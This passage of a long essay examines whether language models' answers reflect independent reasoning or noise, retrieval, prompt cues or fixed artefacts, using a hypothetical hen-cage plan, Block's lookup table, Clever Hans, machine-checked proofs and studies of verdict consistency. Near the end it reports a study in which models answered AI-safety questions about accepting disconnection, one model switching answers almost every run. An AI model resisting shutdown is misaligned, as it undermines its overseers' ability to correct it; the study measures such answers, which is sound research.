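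Shorter prompts with no instruction to reason carefully sometimes produced the same answers. But the bare question "Does anything matter?" brought nihilistic or existentialist replies, and the models wrote long arguments for nihilism on request. In the one exception to the overall pattern, Olmo chose "nothing matters" from four options, although its answer in another chat had favoured human flourishing and less suffering.

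One of several explanations Campolo considers is post-training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which could encourage models to say that suffering matters because it sounds nicer than saying that nothing does. He doubts that this is the main cause, because the models were willing to defend nihilism and because Dolphin, despite its different post-training, gave much the same answers as the rest. The Dolphin evidence is weak, because a model that no longer refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still have a learned opinion about suffering. Campolo accepts that ruling out post-training would require testing models that have had none, which he did not do.

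The prompts may also have nudged the models, since words such as "rational" could favour consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes, or the views of online communities that prize rationality. Campolo replies that "rational" could just as well suggest Immanuel Kant's ethics of duty, and that some prompts without such wording got similar answers. He thinks nudging is only part of the explanation.

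In Campolo's most elaborate exchange, the prompt already contained both the conclusion and the form of the main argument. He asked Gemini to write a prompt that would draw out unbiased moral reasoning, then gave that prompt to Gemini in a new chat. The response argued against nihilism with a wager. If nothing matters, every choice is worth the same, but if experience matters, the choice is critical, so a rational agent should act as if experience matters. The response then concluded that reducing suffering should have priority. The prompt had listed "The minimization of suffering" as a possible answer and named Pascal's Wager as an acceptable way to argue. Campolo noticed that Gemini had brought up suffering while drafting the prompt, and he allows that this could be the result of bias or of reasoning. He tried this procedure only once.

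Another possibility is that the models blend all the moral philosophy in their training data and answer as the average ethicist would. Campolo objects that philosophers have probably written most about Aristotle and Kant, so a blend should favour virtue or duty over suffering. When he told models to answer as the average philosopher, they seemed to give more space to virtue and justice, but he has only a few examples. He ranks this explanation, combined with some bias from the prompts, second.

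He most firmly rejects the idea that models repeat whatever their training text most often says about what matters. If they did, he argues, long prompts would produce the same existentialist musings as the short question. This argument rules out only retrieval that ignores the prompt. What a model retrieves depends on the prompt, so a long request in the style of a philosophy seminar could call up seminar arguments, while a bare question calls up musings. Retrieval of this kind fits all his main findings.

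He prefers the explanation that the models reason from what they know about the world, for instance that some animals are conscious and that severe pain is bad for them. He had leaned toward this view before, in essays such as *With enough knowledge, any conscious agent acts morally*. He concedes that the models may never have gone through such steps explicitly, and calls the findings preliminary.

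The exchanges make pure chance unlikely, because random draws would not lead five systems to the same few values. But there are too few exchanges per model to tell how often a reply like Olmo's would turn up. Campolo also did not alter the models' steps to test whether their conclusions depended on those steps. Because the systems learned from similar human writing, their agreement could come from shared sources as easily as from separate reasoning.

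### Whether anything trained on human text can be independent

Campolo also considers whether human writing is biased about what matters in a way that no model trained on it could overcome. A more general objection is that no conclusion a model reaches is its own, because everything it has learned from text, including what counts as a good reason, came from other people.

The usual reply is that people are taught too. A veterinary student learns from teachers and books how a distressed hen behaves and how to argue a case. If she later objects to a cage design that her teachers never saw, the objection is hers. If being taught ruled out independence, no human would have it either. So independence has to be a matter of degree and relative to a specific influence, such as a phrase in the prompt, a particular book or a round of fine-tuning.

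The influence of a phrase in the prompt is easy to estimate. Suppose a request for a "responsible" plan produces 12 objections in 100 runs. If staff delete the word and still get 11, the objections are nearly independent of it, but if they get only one, the word caused most of them. The morality criterion in the simulated corn harvest was a strong influence, though it did not state the conclusion outright.

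The same approach applies to examples in the training text. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a given type and another that has seen 10,000. The first may have to work out the next problem, while the second can solve it by habit. Even if both write the same correct solution, the first model reaches it more independently of the examples.

This approach requires researchers to judge which influences to test. Deleting every mention of hens would also remove the objections, but only because the model would lose the facts it needs. A phrase such as "at some cost to the hens' comfort" is harder to classify, because it states a relevant fact and also suggests a verdict.

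The comparison with people shows that being taught is compatible with independent reasoning, but not that any model reasons independently. People can check some of what they learn against experience. The veterinary student has felt pain and can watch a hen, whereas a model trained only on text has only other people's descriptions. Campolo imagines replacing horses with unicorns throughout the training data. A language model would then describe unicorns as ordinary animals, but a robot that could touch real horses would be less likely to make this mistake. It is unclear whether moral conclusions need a similar check, and if so, what it would be.

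The reply also doesn't say how to treat training that shapes what a model cares about without giving it a verdict. If the model fine-tuned on everyday advice involving animals objected to a cage plan, its training would have supplied the concern behind the objection, but perhaps not the judgement about that plan. The definition excludes trained-in verdicts but doesn't state how specific a trained-in concern must be to count as one.

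Even a well-defined question about pre-training takes a lot of work to answer. Staff can delete a word from a request in seconds, but to remove the influence of everything people have written about caged hens, developers would have to find all of it and retrain the network without it.

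## Why outputs alone do not identify the process behind them

Almost nobody can retrain a network without the text it has read about caged hens, so in practice people judge a model by its answers. The egg producer has 100 of them. According to a general argument, no collection of answers is enough to establish what process produced them, however large it grows:

1. Any finite set of outputs fits several different internal processes.
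2. On the inputs that someone has actually tested, noise, a fixed artefact, retrieval, cues in the prompt and independent reasoning can all predict the same outputs.
3. A system that learned from human reasoning can produce the signs of reasoning by other means.

Hence outputs alone do not show which process produced them. This is an identifiability problem, meaning that the evidence fits several explanations equally well instead of singling one out. Premise 1 is not enough by itself to establish this, because most conceivable processes are not serious rival explanations, so premises 2 and 3 have to supply realistic ones.

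### Premise 1: a machine that looks everything up

More tests can distinguish two processes only if the processes give different outputs for some input. Suppose a program adds pairs of whole numbers correctly in 1,000 tests, none involving a number above a million. It may add correctly for all numbers, or it may return zero for anything above a million, and tests with larger numbers would show which. But no test of outputs can show whether a correct program adds digit by digit or counts up one at a time, because both methods always give the same answer.

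In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block applied this idea to intelligence. He argued against a view inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. On that view, conversational intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

Block imagines programmers who list every conversation, up to an hour long, in which one party's replies are sensible. The list is huge but finite, because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so much in an hour. A machine stores this list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's reply, it keeps only the conversations that match the whole exchange, and picks again. The machine would respond sensibly to anything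 the judge typed, yet Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything it says, including any clever puns.

Ned Block compares a machine that looks up stored replies to a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. The intelligence in Jones's play is the grandmasters'. Similarly, if a model copied an objection to cages from a pamphlet, the objection would reflect the pamphlet writer's reasoning rather than the model's.

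The obvious objection is that such a machine could not exist. Block supposes that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation uses about 100 of them. The list would need $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ entries, far more than there are particles in the universe. A language model with 235 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, stores about 3.8 trillion bits, far too few to hold the list entry by entry.

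Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. That reply works for his purpose, but the egg producer wants to know what happened inside an actual machine, and no actual machine contains the full list. The producer can therefore rule out a complete lookup table as an explanation.

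The impossibly large numbers do not rule out smaller tables. Block suggests a hybrid with a modest number of stored conversations and a set of tricks for everything else. The producer's staff tested only one request, which they sent 100 times, so a table with a single row holding 88 approvals and 12 objections would reproduce the results exactly. The numbers count against a table only if the tests range widely over requests nobody could have prepared for. Even then, the case against the table relies on knowing how much the machine can store, which is a fact about its internals. Block makes a similar point about defining intelligence as sensible behaviour that avoids an explosive search, because that definition includes a condition on internal processing.

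*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, rejects his diagnosis, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes. If that is right, a behavioural definition of intelligence may survive. But settling what makes something intelligent would not show the producer whether a given objection came from a stored list.

People constantly judge each other's reasoning from what they say and do. This is consistent with Premise 1, because they also draw on a lot of background knowledge about how people work. Block, for example, considers whether people might be lookup machines too, and answers that common sense and experiments in cognitive psychology count heavily against it. People know much less about how language models work, so the same words from a model are weaker evidence about the process behind them.

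### Premise 2: good scores, bad scores and what they leave open

Clever Hans, the horse in Kambhampati's comparison, gave public demonstrations of arithmetic in Germany in the early twentieth century. A commission of 13 experts found no trickery, according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans was right 89% of the time when his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, knew the answer and Hans could see him, but only 6% of the time when von Osten did not know the answer. The horse had been reacting to small movements that von Osten did not know he was making.

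Bayes' rule shows why the public demonstrations could never have settled the matter. For any result $R$,

$$\frac{P(\text{cues} \mid R)}{P(\text{arithmetic} \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid \text{cues})}{P(R \mid \text{arithmetic})} \times \frac{P(\text{cues})}{P(\text{arithmetic})}.$$

When von Osten knew the answers and stood in view, Hans should have scored about 89% whether he was doing arithmetic or relying on cues. The first fraction on the right was therefore 1, and another thousand correct answers would not have changed the odds. When von Osten did not know the answers, Hans should still have scored 89% if he could do arithmetic, but only about 6% if he needed cues. Each wrong answer was then 0.94/0.11, or about 8.5, times as likely if Hans relied on cues, so three wrong answers multiply the odds that he did by more than 600.

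The 100 identical requests about the hens resemble the public demonstrations. Each of the five explanations is consistent with a 12% objection rate, so we cannot use that rate to choose between them.

Pfungst's success is also the best objection to premise 2, because he got an answer from outputs alone, under well-chosen conditions. A careful tester can largely do the same with a language model, and premise 2 is only about the inputs tested so far. But Pfungst's result was so informative because Hans failed when nobody present knew the answers. Had Hans still scored 89%, that would have excluded cues from the questioner but left other explanations open, such as a memorised set of questions. Tests of this kind eliminate explanations one at a time, and only those that somebody has thought of. The 13 experts, for example, had looked for trickery, which was not how Hans got his answers.

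Failures can also mislead. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained small networks to answer questions about an invented world of entities and relations. A two-hop question names a starting point and two relations to follow, much like "Who employs Ana's sister?" The networks have 30 million parameters and use recurrent depth, meaning they run the same four layers repeatedly before answering, which adds computation without adding weights. There are 40 possible answers.

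At one point in training, a network's accuracy on new two-hop questions was 2.5%, the rate expected from guessing among 40 answers. At the same point, an internal measure of sensitivity to content reached 93.25, compared with 88.5 for a control based on parsing and a threshold of 89.5 that Lam-Muir had fixed in advance. He concludes only that the signal modestly exceeded its control and the threshold while accuracy on new problems was near chance. He does not treat this as the date on which the network acquired any mechanism, and it is not evidence that the network could already solve the problems. The narrow conclusion is enough for premise 2, because it shows that a network can score at chance and still have a content-sensitive signal inside.

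Lam-Muir had also registered a program to classify the study's accuracy curves by shape. On four-hop questions, one network scored zero in 71.3% of 1,643 measurements and never got more than 3 out of 40 right, yet the program labelled the curve a "distributed climb". Its rules gave too much weight to the single highest value, and he reports that pure noise would reliably get the same label in a series that long.

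Networks with equal scores may also have learned different methods. A network given the questions as abstract symbols took 70 epochs (rounds of training) to pass the three-hop test, while one given them as English-like sentences took 13,055. Both ended up scoring above 95% on new questions. Lam-Muir points out that he did not test whether they learned the same method. He studied one invented world and one type of small network, so these figures do not apply to commercial chatbots. He also does not think better ways of reading a network's internal state would be enough to identify its computation, because different internal explanations can fit the same evidence.

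### Premise 3: the signs without the mechanism

A simple program can produce the signs of reasoning. Block describes a program of about 200 lines, written by Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it replied with a stock question about fathers. It rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore its abilities, but Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

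A language model's training text is full of people weighing considerations, changing their minds and explaining why, so the model may write as they do without having weighed anything.

Researchers have recently examined the difference between matching behaviour and sharing a mechanism in a model called Centaur. Its developers fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million decisions that people made in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts human choices across many kinds of task, and its developers present it as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition.

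In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for crediting a system with the mechanism that explains a person's performance because the system performs like a person. They argue that a close fit to human choices is unsurprising in a model trained to produce that fit. Many internal processes could produce it, including ones based on retrieval or shallow rules of thumb.

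Da Pelo and colleagues also tested the claim with the two-step task, a standard experiment on how people learn from rewards. They gave other language models a description of the task's structure but no special training on it. These models matched human choices about as well as Centaur did, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Centaur's developers had also reported that its internal representations became more similar to human brain activity after fine-tuning, but Da Pelo and colleagues found high similarity in models without that fine-tuning too. So neither kind of match required Centaur's fine-tuning.

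This is good evidence against treating a behavioural match as proof of a human-like mechanism. It is weaker evidence against reasoning, because a system might reason differently from humans. Block imagines Martians who behave just as people do but have very different psychological mechanisms. He says that denying they are intelligent for that reason alone would be "crude human chauvinism". Da Pelo and colleagues compare today's AI systems to aeroplanes, which do fly, though by different means from birds.

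A harder objection to premise 3 is that Block's table, which lists a sensible reply to every request, would be too large to store. A system that keeps giving sensible replies to new requests must therefore use something more compact than a list. For problems that take many dependent steps, the most compact method may be to carry out the steps. On this view, a system that imitates reasoning well enough over a wide enough range of problems is reasoning.

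This objection is plausible, and it makes premise 3 much less secure for a model that regularly solves hard, unfamiliar problems. It weakens the premise less for a single page about caged hens, because people have written a great deal about them and a model doesn't need a compact general method to produce another page. The objection also concerns what a system must be able to do across a wide range of problems, and a model that can reason may still repeat a slogan, just as a person may.

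### What a machine-checked proof rules out

The most impressive behaviour to date is in mathematics, where AI systems proved several major open problems in 2026. One was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he had found a proof "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). He released the proof as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

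The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the proof and published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) the next day. They certify that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid according to several independent checkers. Two of those checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error.

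To see whether noise could have produced something like this, we can consider a much shorter proof of 1,000 steps. We call a step good if it is valid and leads towards the theorem. If each step is good with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are good is $p^{1000}$.

| Chance that a step is good | Chance of 1,000 good steps in a row | Average number of draws if bad steps can be discarded at once |
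|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10^{-1000}$ | 10,000 |
| 50% | about $10^{-301}$ | 2,000 |
| 90% | about $2 \times 10^{-46}$ | about 1,110 |
| 99% | about 1 in 23,000 | about 1,010 |
| 99.9% | about 37% | about 1,001 |

For practical purposes, noise alone cannot produce a long correct proof. Steps written at random would be good far less than 10% of the time, since most strings of symbols are not even valid Lean. Even if each step had a 50% chance of being good, a computer that had made a billion attempts every second since the Big Bang would have had less than a 1 in $10^{274}$ chance of success.

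The last column shows how this estimate can mislead. If a checker caught every bad step immediately, tossing a coin would be enough to finish the proof after about 2,000 draws. Lean catches only invalid steps, so blind guessing with Lean's help would get lost among valid steps that lead nowhere. But a model that guesses moderately well and uses Lean to discard its errors might finish the proof. Chance would then supply many of the candidates, and the credit would belong to both the model and Lean. The finished proof doesn't show how many attempts failed.

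The proof also counts against some of the other explanations. A fixed artefact, such as a preference for the first option listed, does not produce 17 million lines of valid mathematics. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the model could have copied or that developers could have trained it to give.

*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Part of what looks like the model's reasoning may therefore have been his. Other results are harder to credit to a human guide. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a comparison between Alpöge's months of work with Claude and the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came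 from a single prompt. In November, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since 1979 that is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude discovered the result and wrote both the 70-page paper and some 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation.

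Once noise, artefacts and plain copying are ruled out, the remaining candidates are independent reasoning and retrieval in Kambhampati's broad sense. Someone who believes that models reason can fairly ask how these two still differ. If a system selects thousands of known ideas and combines them so that each supports the next, and the result is a theorem nobody had proved, calling that retrieval seems to stretch the word to cover most of what mathematicians do.

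That reply makes pure recall a poor explanation of these proofs, but it doesn't show that the process that produced them had the same structure as the finished proofs. Each line of a finished proof depends logically on earlier ones. Independent reasoning requires that the model's own steps led it to the conclusion, and it may have found the pieces in a quite different order. The checkers ran on an exported file, and they would have accepted the same file from a person, a model or one of Block's tables.

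Mathematicians proved Fermat's Last Theorem decades ago. Anthropic describes a run in which Claude agents wrote a full Lean proof of it in eleven days, largely on their own. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. This proof rules out noise as firmly as the Riemann proof does. But the model could have read the published argument, so retrieval is a much better explanation here than it is for the Riemann proof. The two cases differ in whether a proof had already been published, which inspecting the code would not reveal.

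### From theorems to a verdict on hens

Behaviour can rule out pure noise when an answer is very unlikely to arise by chance and can be checked in a way everyone accepts. This holds even when nobody requested the answer. In August 2026, Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, Claude did not prove the hypothesis at that point, but it improved a lower bound in a related question about the zeta function from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic calls the result an unintended by-product of the request. Its mathematicians examined the work and a Lean version passed the standard check, which ruled out the possibility that the result was a fluke.

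How strongly an output suggests reasoning rather than noise depends on how small the set of acceptable answers is and whether someone can specify that set in advance. For a theorem, the Lean proof checker determines which proofs are acceptable. A model's objection to smaller cages is harder to assess. Its verdict is one of two options, so a coin flip would produce it half the time. The page of argument around the verdict is improbable, but so is any particular page of text, including nonsense. People also disagree about which value judgements are acceptable, and often that disagreement is what they wanted the model's help with.

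In the case of the hens, the proofs make it more believable that a model could work out an objection for itself, and so more likely that some of the 12 came about that way. But they don't help identify which ones, or distinguish a worked-out objection from a well-remembered one.

Parts of an objection may still be checkable. Suppose one of the 12 uses the dimensions in the plan to calculate that each hen would have 430 square centimetres of floor, and staff confirm the figure. A three-digit number picked at random would match about once in 900 tries, so that part is probably not noise. But two careful people could agree on the figure and still disagree about the objection's conclusion that the savings are not worth it.

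## Repeating and rewording the question: what consistency shows

The egg producer's staff have so far sent the same request 100 times in the same wording. An easy next step is to edit the request and see whether the verdicts change.

### The noise-floor test

Researchers can turn this idea into a test with four steps:

1. Send the identical request many times and work out how often two answers differ. This rate is the noise floor.
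2. Make edits that should not matter, such as a typo or a different name for the farm. Work out how often an answer to the edited request differs from an answer to the original. Each such difference is a flip.
3. Make edits that should matter, such as larger cages or a note that the hens will be unable to turn round, and count the flips again.
4. Compare the flip rates with the noise floor and with each other.

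Without step 1, staff could mistake ordinary randomness for an effect of their edits. Suppose a model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time. Two runs will give different answers, in either order, in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of pairs. So if a researcher rewords the question and 9.5% of the answers change, there is no evidence that the rewording had an effect. For the hens, with 88 approvals and 12 objections, the noise floor (the share of pairs that differ by chance) is 2 × 0.88 × 0.12, or about 21%.

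An edit can push the flip rate up or down. If a share $p$ of the answers to the original request are objections, and a share $q$ of the answers to the edited request, the flip rate is $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. This exceeds the noise floor by $(q-p)(1-2p)$, which can be negative. Here are some invented results:

| Version of the request | Objections in 100 runs | Flip rate against the original |
|---|---|---|
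| Identical | 12 | 21.1% |
| Extra space added | 13 | 21.9% |
| Note that the hens will be unable to turn round | 60 | 57.6% |
| Cages larger than the present ones | 0 | 12.0% |

Making the cages larger removes every objection, yet the flip rate falls below the noise floor. The edited request gets the same answer every time, so the only flips come from the original's 12 objections. Staff who looked only at flip rates might conclude that cage size made no difference. They should also compare how often each version draws an objection, which takes many runs. With 100 runs of each version, chance alone produces a gap of ten or more objections about 4% of the time.

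Results like these would be strong evidence against random answering, because random answers wouldn't depend on the size of a cage. They would also be evidence against a fixed bias, such as favouring the first option listed. They would not rule out retrieval, because a model that had only learned to associate cramped hens with complaints would respond to the same edits.

### Moral verdicts on everyday quarrels

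*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this on real moral questions, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, all now old, judged each post. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. A fifth model wrote 11 edited versions of every post. The four models made 35,268 judgements of the original posts and 129,156 of the edited ones.

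There were three kinds of edits. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the first or third person without the forum's slang. Persuasion edits added a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict.

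| Model | Posts without three identical verdicts in three runs | Flips: surface | Flips: point of view | Flips: persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface flips, at 7.5%, fall largely within the noise floor, the models' disagreement with themselves, which ranged from about 4% to 13%. The comparison is less favourable than it looks, because the noise floor counts posts on which three runs failed to agree completely, while a flip means that one run differed from the majority verdict of three. For the model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time, three runs fail to agree 14.3% of the time, but a fourth run differs from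 their majority only 5.7% of the time.

GPT-4.1's noise floor, measured the same way as the flips, was probably between 1% and 3%, well below its surface flip rate of 7.3%. DeepSeek V3 was so erratic that randomness could explain much of its 8.2%. So the surface edits probably changed some verdicts, though not many. A few of those changes may have been reasonable, since one edit removed the narrator's height and weight from a story about body image.

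Point-of-view edits had a much larger effect by any measure. Some were as small as changing "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?", which uses the forum's abbreviation for its standard question, to "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" First-person versions flipped 21.3% of verdicts and third-person versions 27.3%. But the models also received different instructions with these versions, including new names for the verdicts, so the narrator's perspective may not be the only cause. The forum's users also have their own habits of judgement, and a model may apply them only when it recognises the forum.

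Persuasion edits are harder to interpret because they can add evidence. If a narrator admits to having behaved this way before, a sensible judge might well become stricter. In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Replacing his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" led three of the four models to switch from blaming no one to blaming him. Across all posts, lines like this raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. That counts against the idea that the models simply agree with the narrator, but it doesn't establish whether they inferred something about his character or reacted to a familiar kind of sentence.

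The flips were concentrated in close cases. Verdicts that no one was at fault flipped 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party.

In the main experiment, the models gave their verdict before explaining it, so the explanations cannot have produced the verdicts. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation first, 22.8% of verdicts on a sample of unedited posts changed. It would be tempting to credit the reasoning for this. But moving the same instructions into the system message, a separate block of text for standing instructions, changed 22.5%, and that adds nothing to reason about. (Both rates are high partly because the sample contained equal numbers of four verdicts, including the fragile ones.)

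Four reasoning models also had an overall flip rate of 19.4% when the format of the instructions changed. When a model re-examined its conclusion in its chain of thought under all three formats, its verdicts agreed across formats only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it did so under none. Different models tended to re-examine the same posts, so hard cases probably cause both the re-examination and the inconsistency.

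### Whether models have stable preferences

Surveys of models' values face the same difficulty. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models 180 opinion questions, changing only the format. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey. Reversing the answer options could therefore lead a researcher to match the same model to a different culture.

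Despite the title, "randomness" describes much of this poorly. Khan and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so sampling should have had little effect, and a format that always shifts the answers in the same direction produces a systematic artefact.

They also revisited a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When GPT-4o had to favour one country's people over another's, it produced a ranking of 11 countries. When it could also answer "no preference", it did so in every comparison and the ranking disappeared. This shows that a forced choice can turn a very slight lean, or a way of breaking ties, into what looks like a scale of values. The model may still have leanings, because developers may have trained it to call all lives equal whenever it can.

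More recent work finds that models' preferences usually stay the same after small edits to the prompt but often change with the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models. They asked for the same choices either directly or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Changing the task significantly changed Llama 3.3 70B's ranking of countries in 37% of comparisons. Paraphrasing did so in 10%, and changing the temperature did so in 5%, about the rate expected by chance.

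The models' broad priorities stayed similar across tasks. Their rankings of 50 outcomes, ranging from cured diseases to sums of money, had an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But the rate at which a model traded one outcome against another differed between tasks by a factor of 2.47 for the typical pair. Animal welfare was among the less stable topics, so the egg producer's model may judge the plan differently in a memo than in a press release, even though the hens' situation has not changed. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether a new task changes the model's preferences or its guess about what the user wants.

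Sometimes a preference should change with the question. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how models rank films. For four large models, rankings from similarly worded questions about preference correlated at about 0.85. Rankings from a question about which film to recommend to a general audience correlated with the others at only about 0.3. A good film critic would also answer those two questions differently, so the drop isn't a sign of noise.

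Stability alone is weak evidence that a model has good reasons for its answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) found that nine models' favourite flights, restaurants and products settled quickly under repeated sampling and held up when the prompt changed, yet the models mostly disagreed about which were best. Stable preferences may also have trivial reasons. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports strong and reproducible preferences for or against features such as length, alphabetical order and the mix of vowels. A model that picks a baby's name for its vowels would pass a repetition test, and would also pass a rewording test unless the test varied the vowels.

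A tester can also push the model towards each side in turn, instead of making neutral edits. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) contains 115,000 pairs of prompts built from controversies on Wikipedia. One prompt in a pair might ask the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes that they help. A second model scores the two replies from 0, for contradictory views, to 100, for the same view. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.3 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 66.1, while GPT-4o scored 24.6 and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19.5.

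A high score means the instructions had less influence on the view expressed, which is some evidence of independence from the prompt. But the score treats two refusals as perfect agreement, and a model that repeated a verdict learned in training would also score very high. A low score is ambiguous too, because the model may have treated the prompt as an exercise, like a debating coach who writes a speech for each side without changing her mind.

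### Error-incoherence

When a model is wrong, it may make the same mistake every time or a different one in each run. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure the balance between these. They divide a model's error into bias, which is the error of its average answer, and variance, which is the spread of its answers around that average:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

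Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. For a set of questions $q_i$,

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}.$$

It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistake in every run, and it approaches 1 as the average answer approaches the correct one while individual answers still go wrong.

Suppose a question has four options, A to D, and A is correct. We write each answer as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error of an answer is the sum of the squared differences between its list and the correct one. Choosing B, which is (0, 1, 0, 0), gives an error of 1² + 1² = 2.

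A model that always chooses B has an average answer of (0, 1, 0, 0). Its squared bias is 2 and its variance is 0, so its error-incoherence is 0.

Now suppose the model chooses at random, with equal probability, among B, C and D. Its average answer is (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which gives a squared bias of 1 + 3 × (1/3)² = 4/3. Each answer differs from the average by 2/3 on the chosen option and by 1/3 on the other two wrong ones, so the variance is (2/3)² + 2 × (1/3)² = 2/3. The total error is still 2, and error-incoherence is only 1/3. Most of the error counts as bias because the model never chooses A, even though it picks among the wrong answers at random.

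| Pattern of answers | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly among B, C and D | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Evenly among all four | 3/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model in the bottom row is right nine times out of ten and has the highest error-incoherence, well above that of blind guessing. Its rare mistakes are departures from its usual, correct answer. When each answer names a single option, the variance equals the chance that two runs disagree, which is the same quantity as the noise floor.

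Hägele and colleagues mostly used a logarithmic measure of error, but found the same patterns with squared error. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. On the two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), they ran each question three times with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance includes the effect of changing the examples. Thirty samples gave stable averages over a whole test, but not necessarily a stable figure for any single question, which is what someone interested in one particular question would want.

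The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. Besides the two tests, they repaired software and answered questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every run.

The most robust finding is that more of the models' error came from variance on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs of the same question. Runs with longer-than-median reasoning were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in most of them, but this effect was much weaker.

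Model size did not affect consistency in the same way everywhere. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the remaining errors were less consistent.

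Averaging several answers, known as ensembling, reduces the variance. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging $E$ answers divided the variance by about $E$ and left the bias unchanged. For the model that chooses evenly among three wrong options, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 2/3 to 1/15 and error-incoherence from 1/3 to about 0.05, so the averaged answer would be very consistent but still wrong.

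### Objections to the measure

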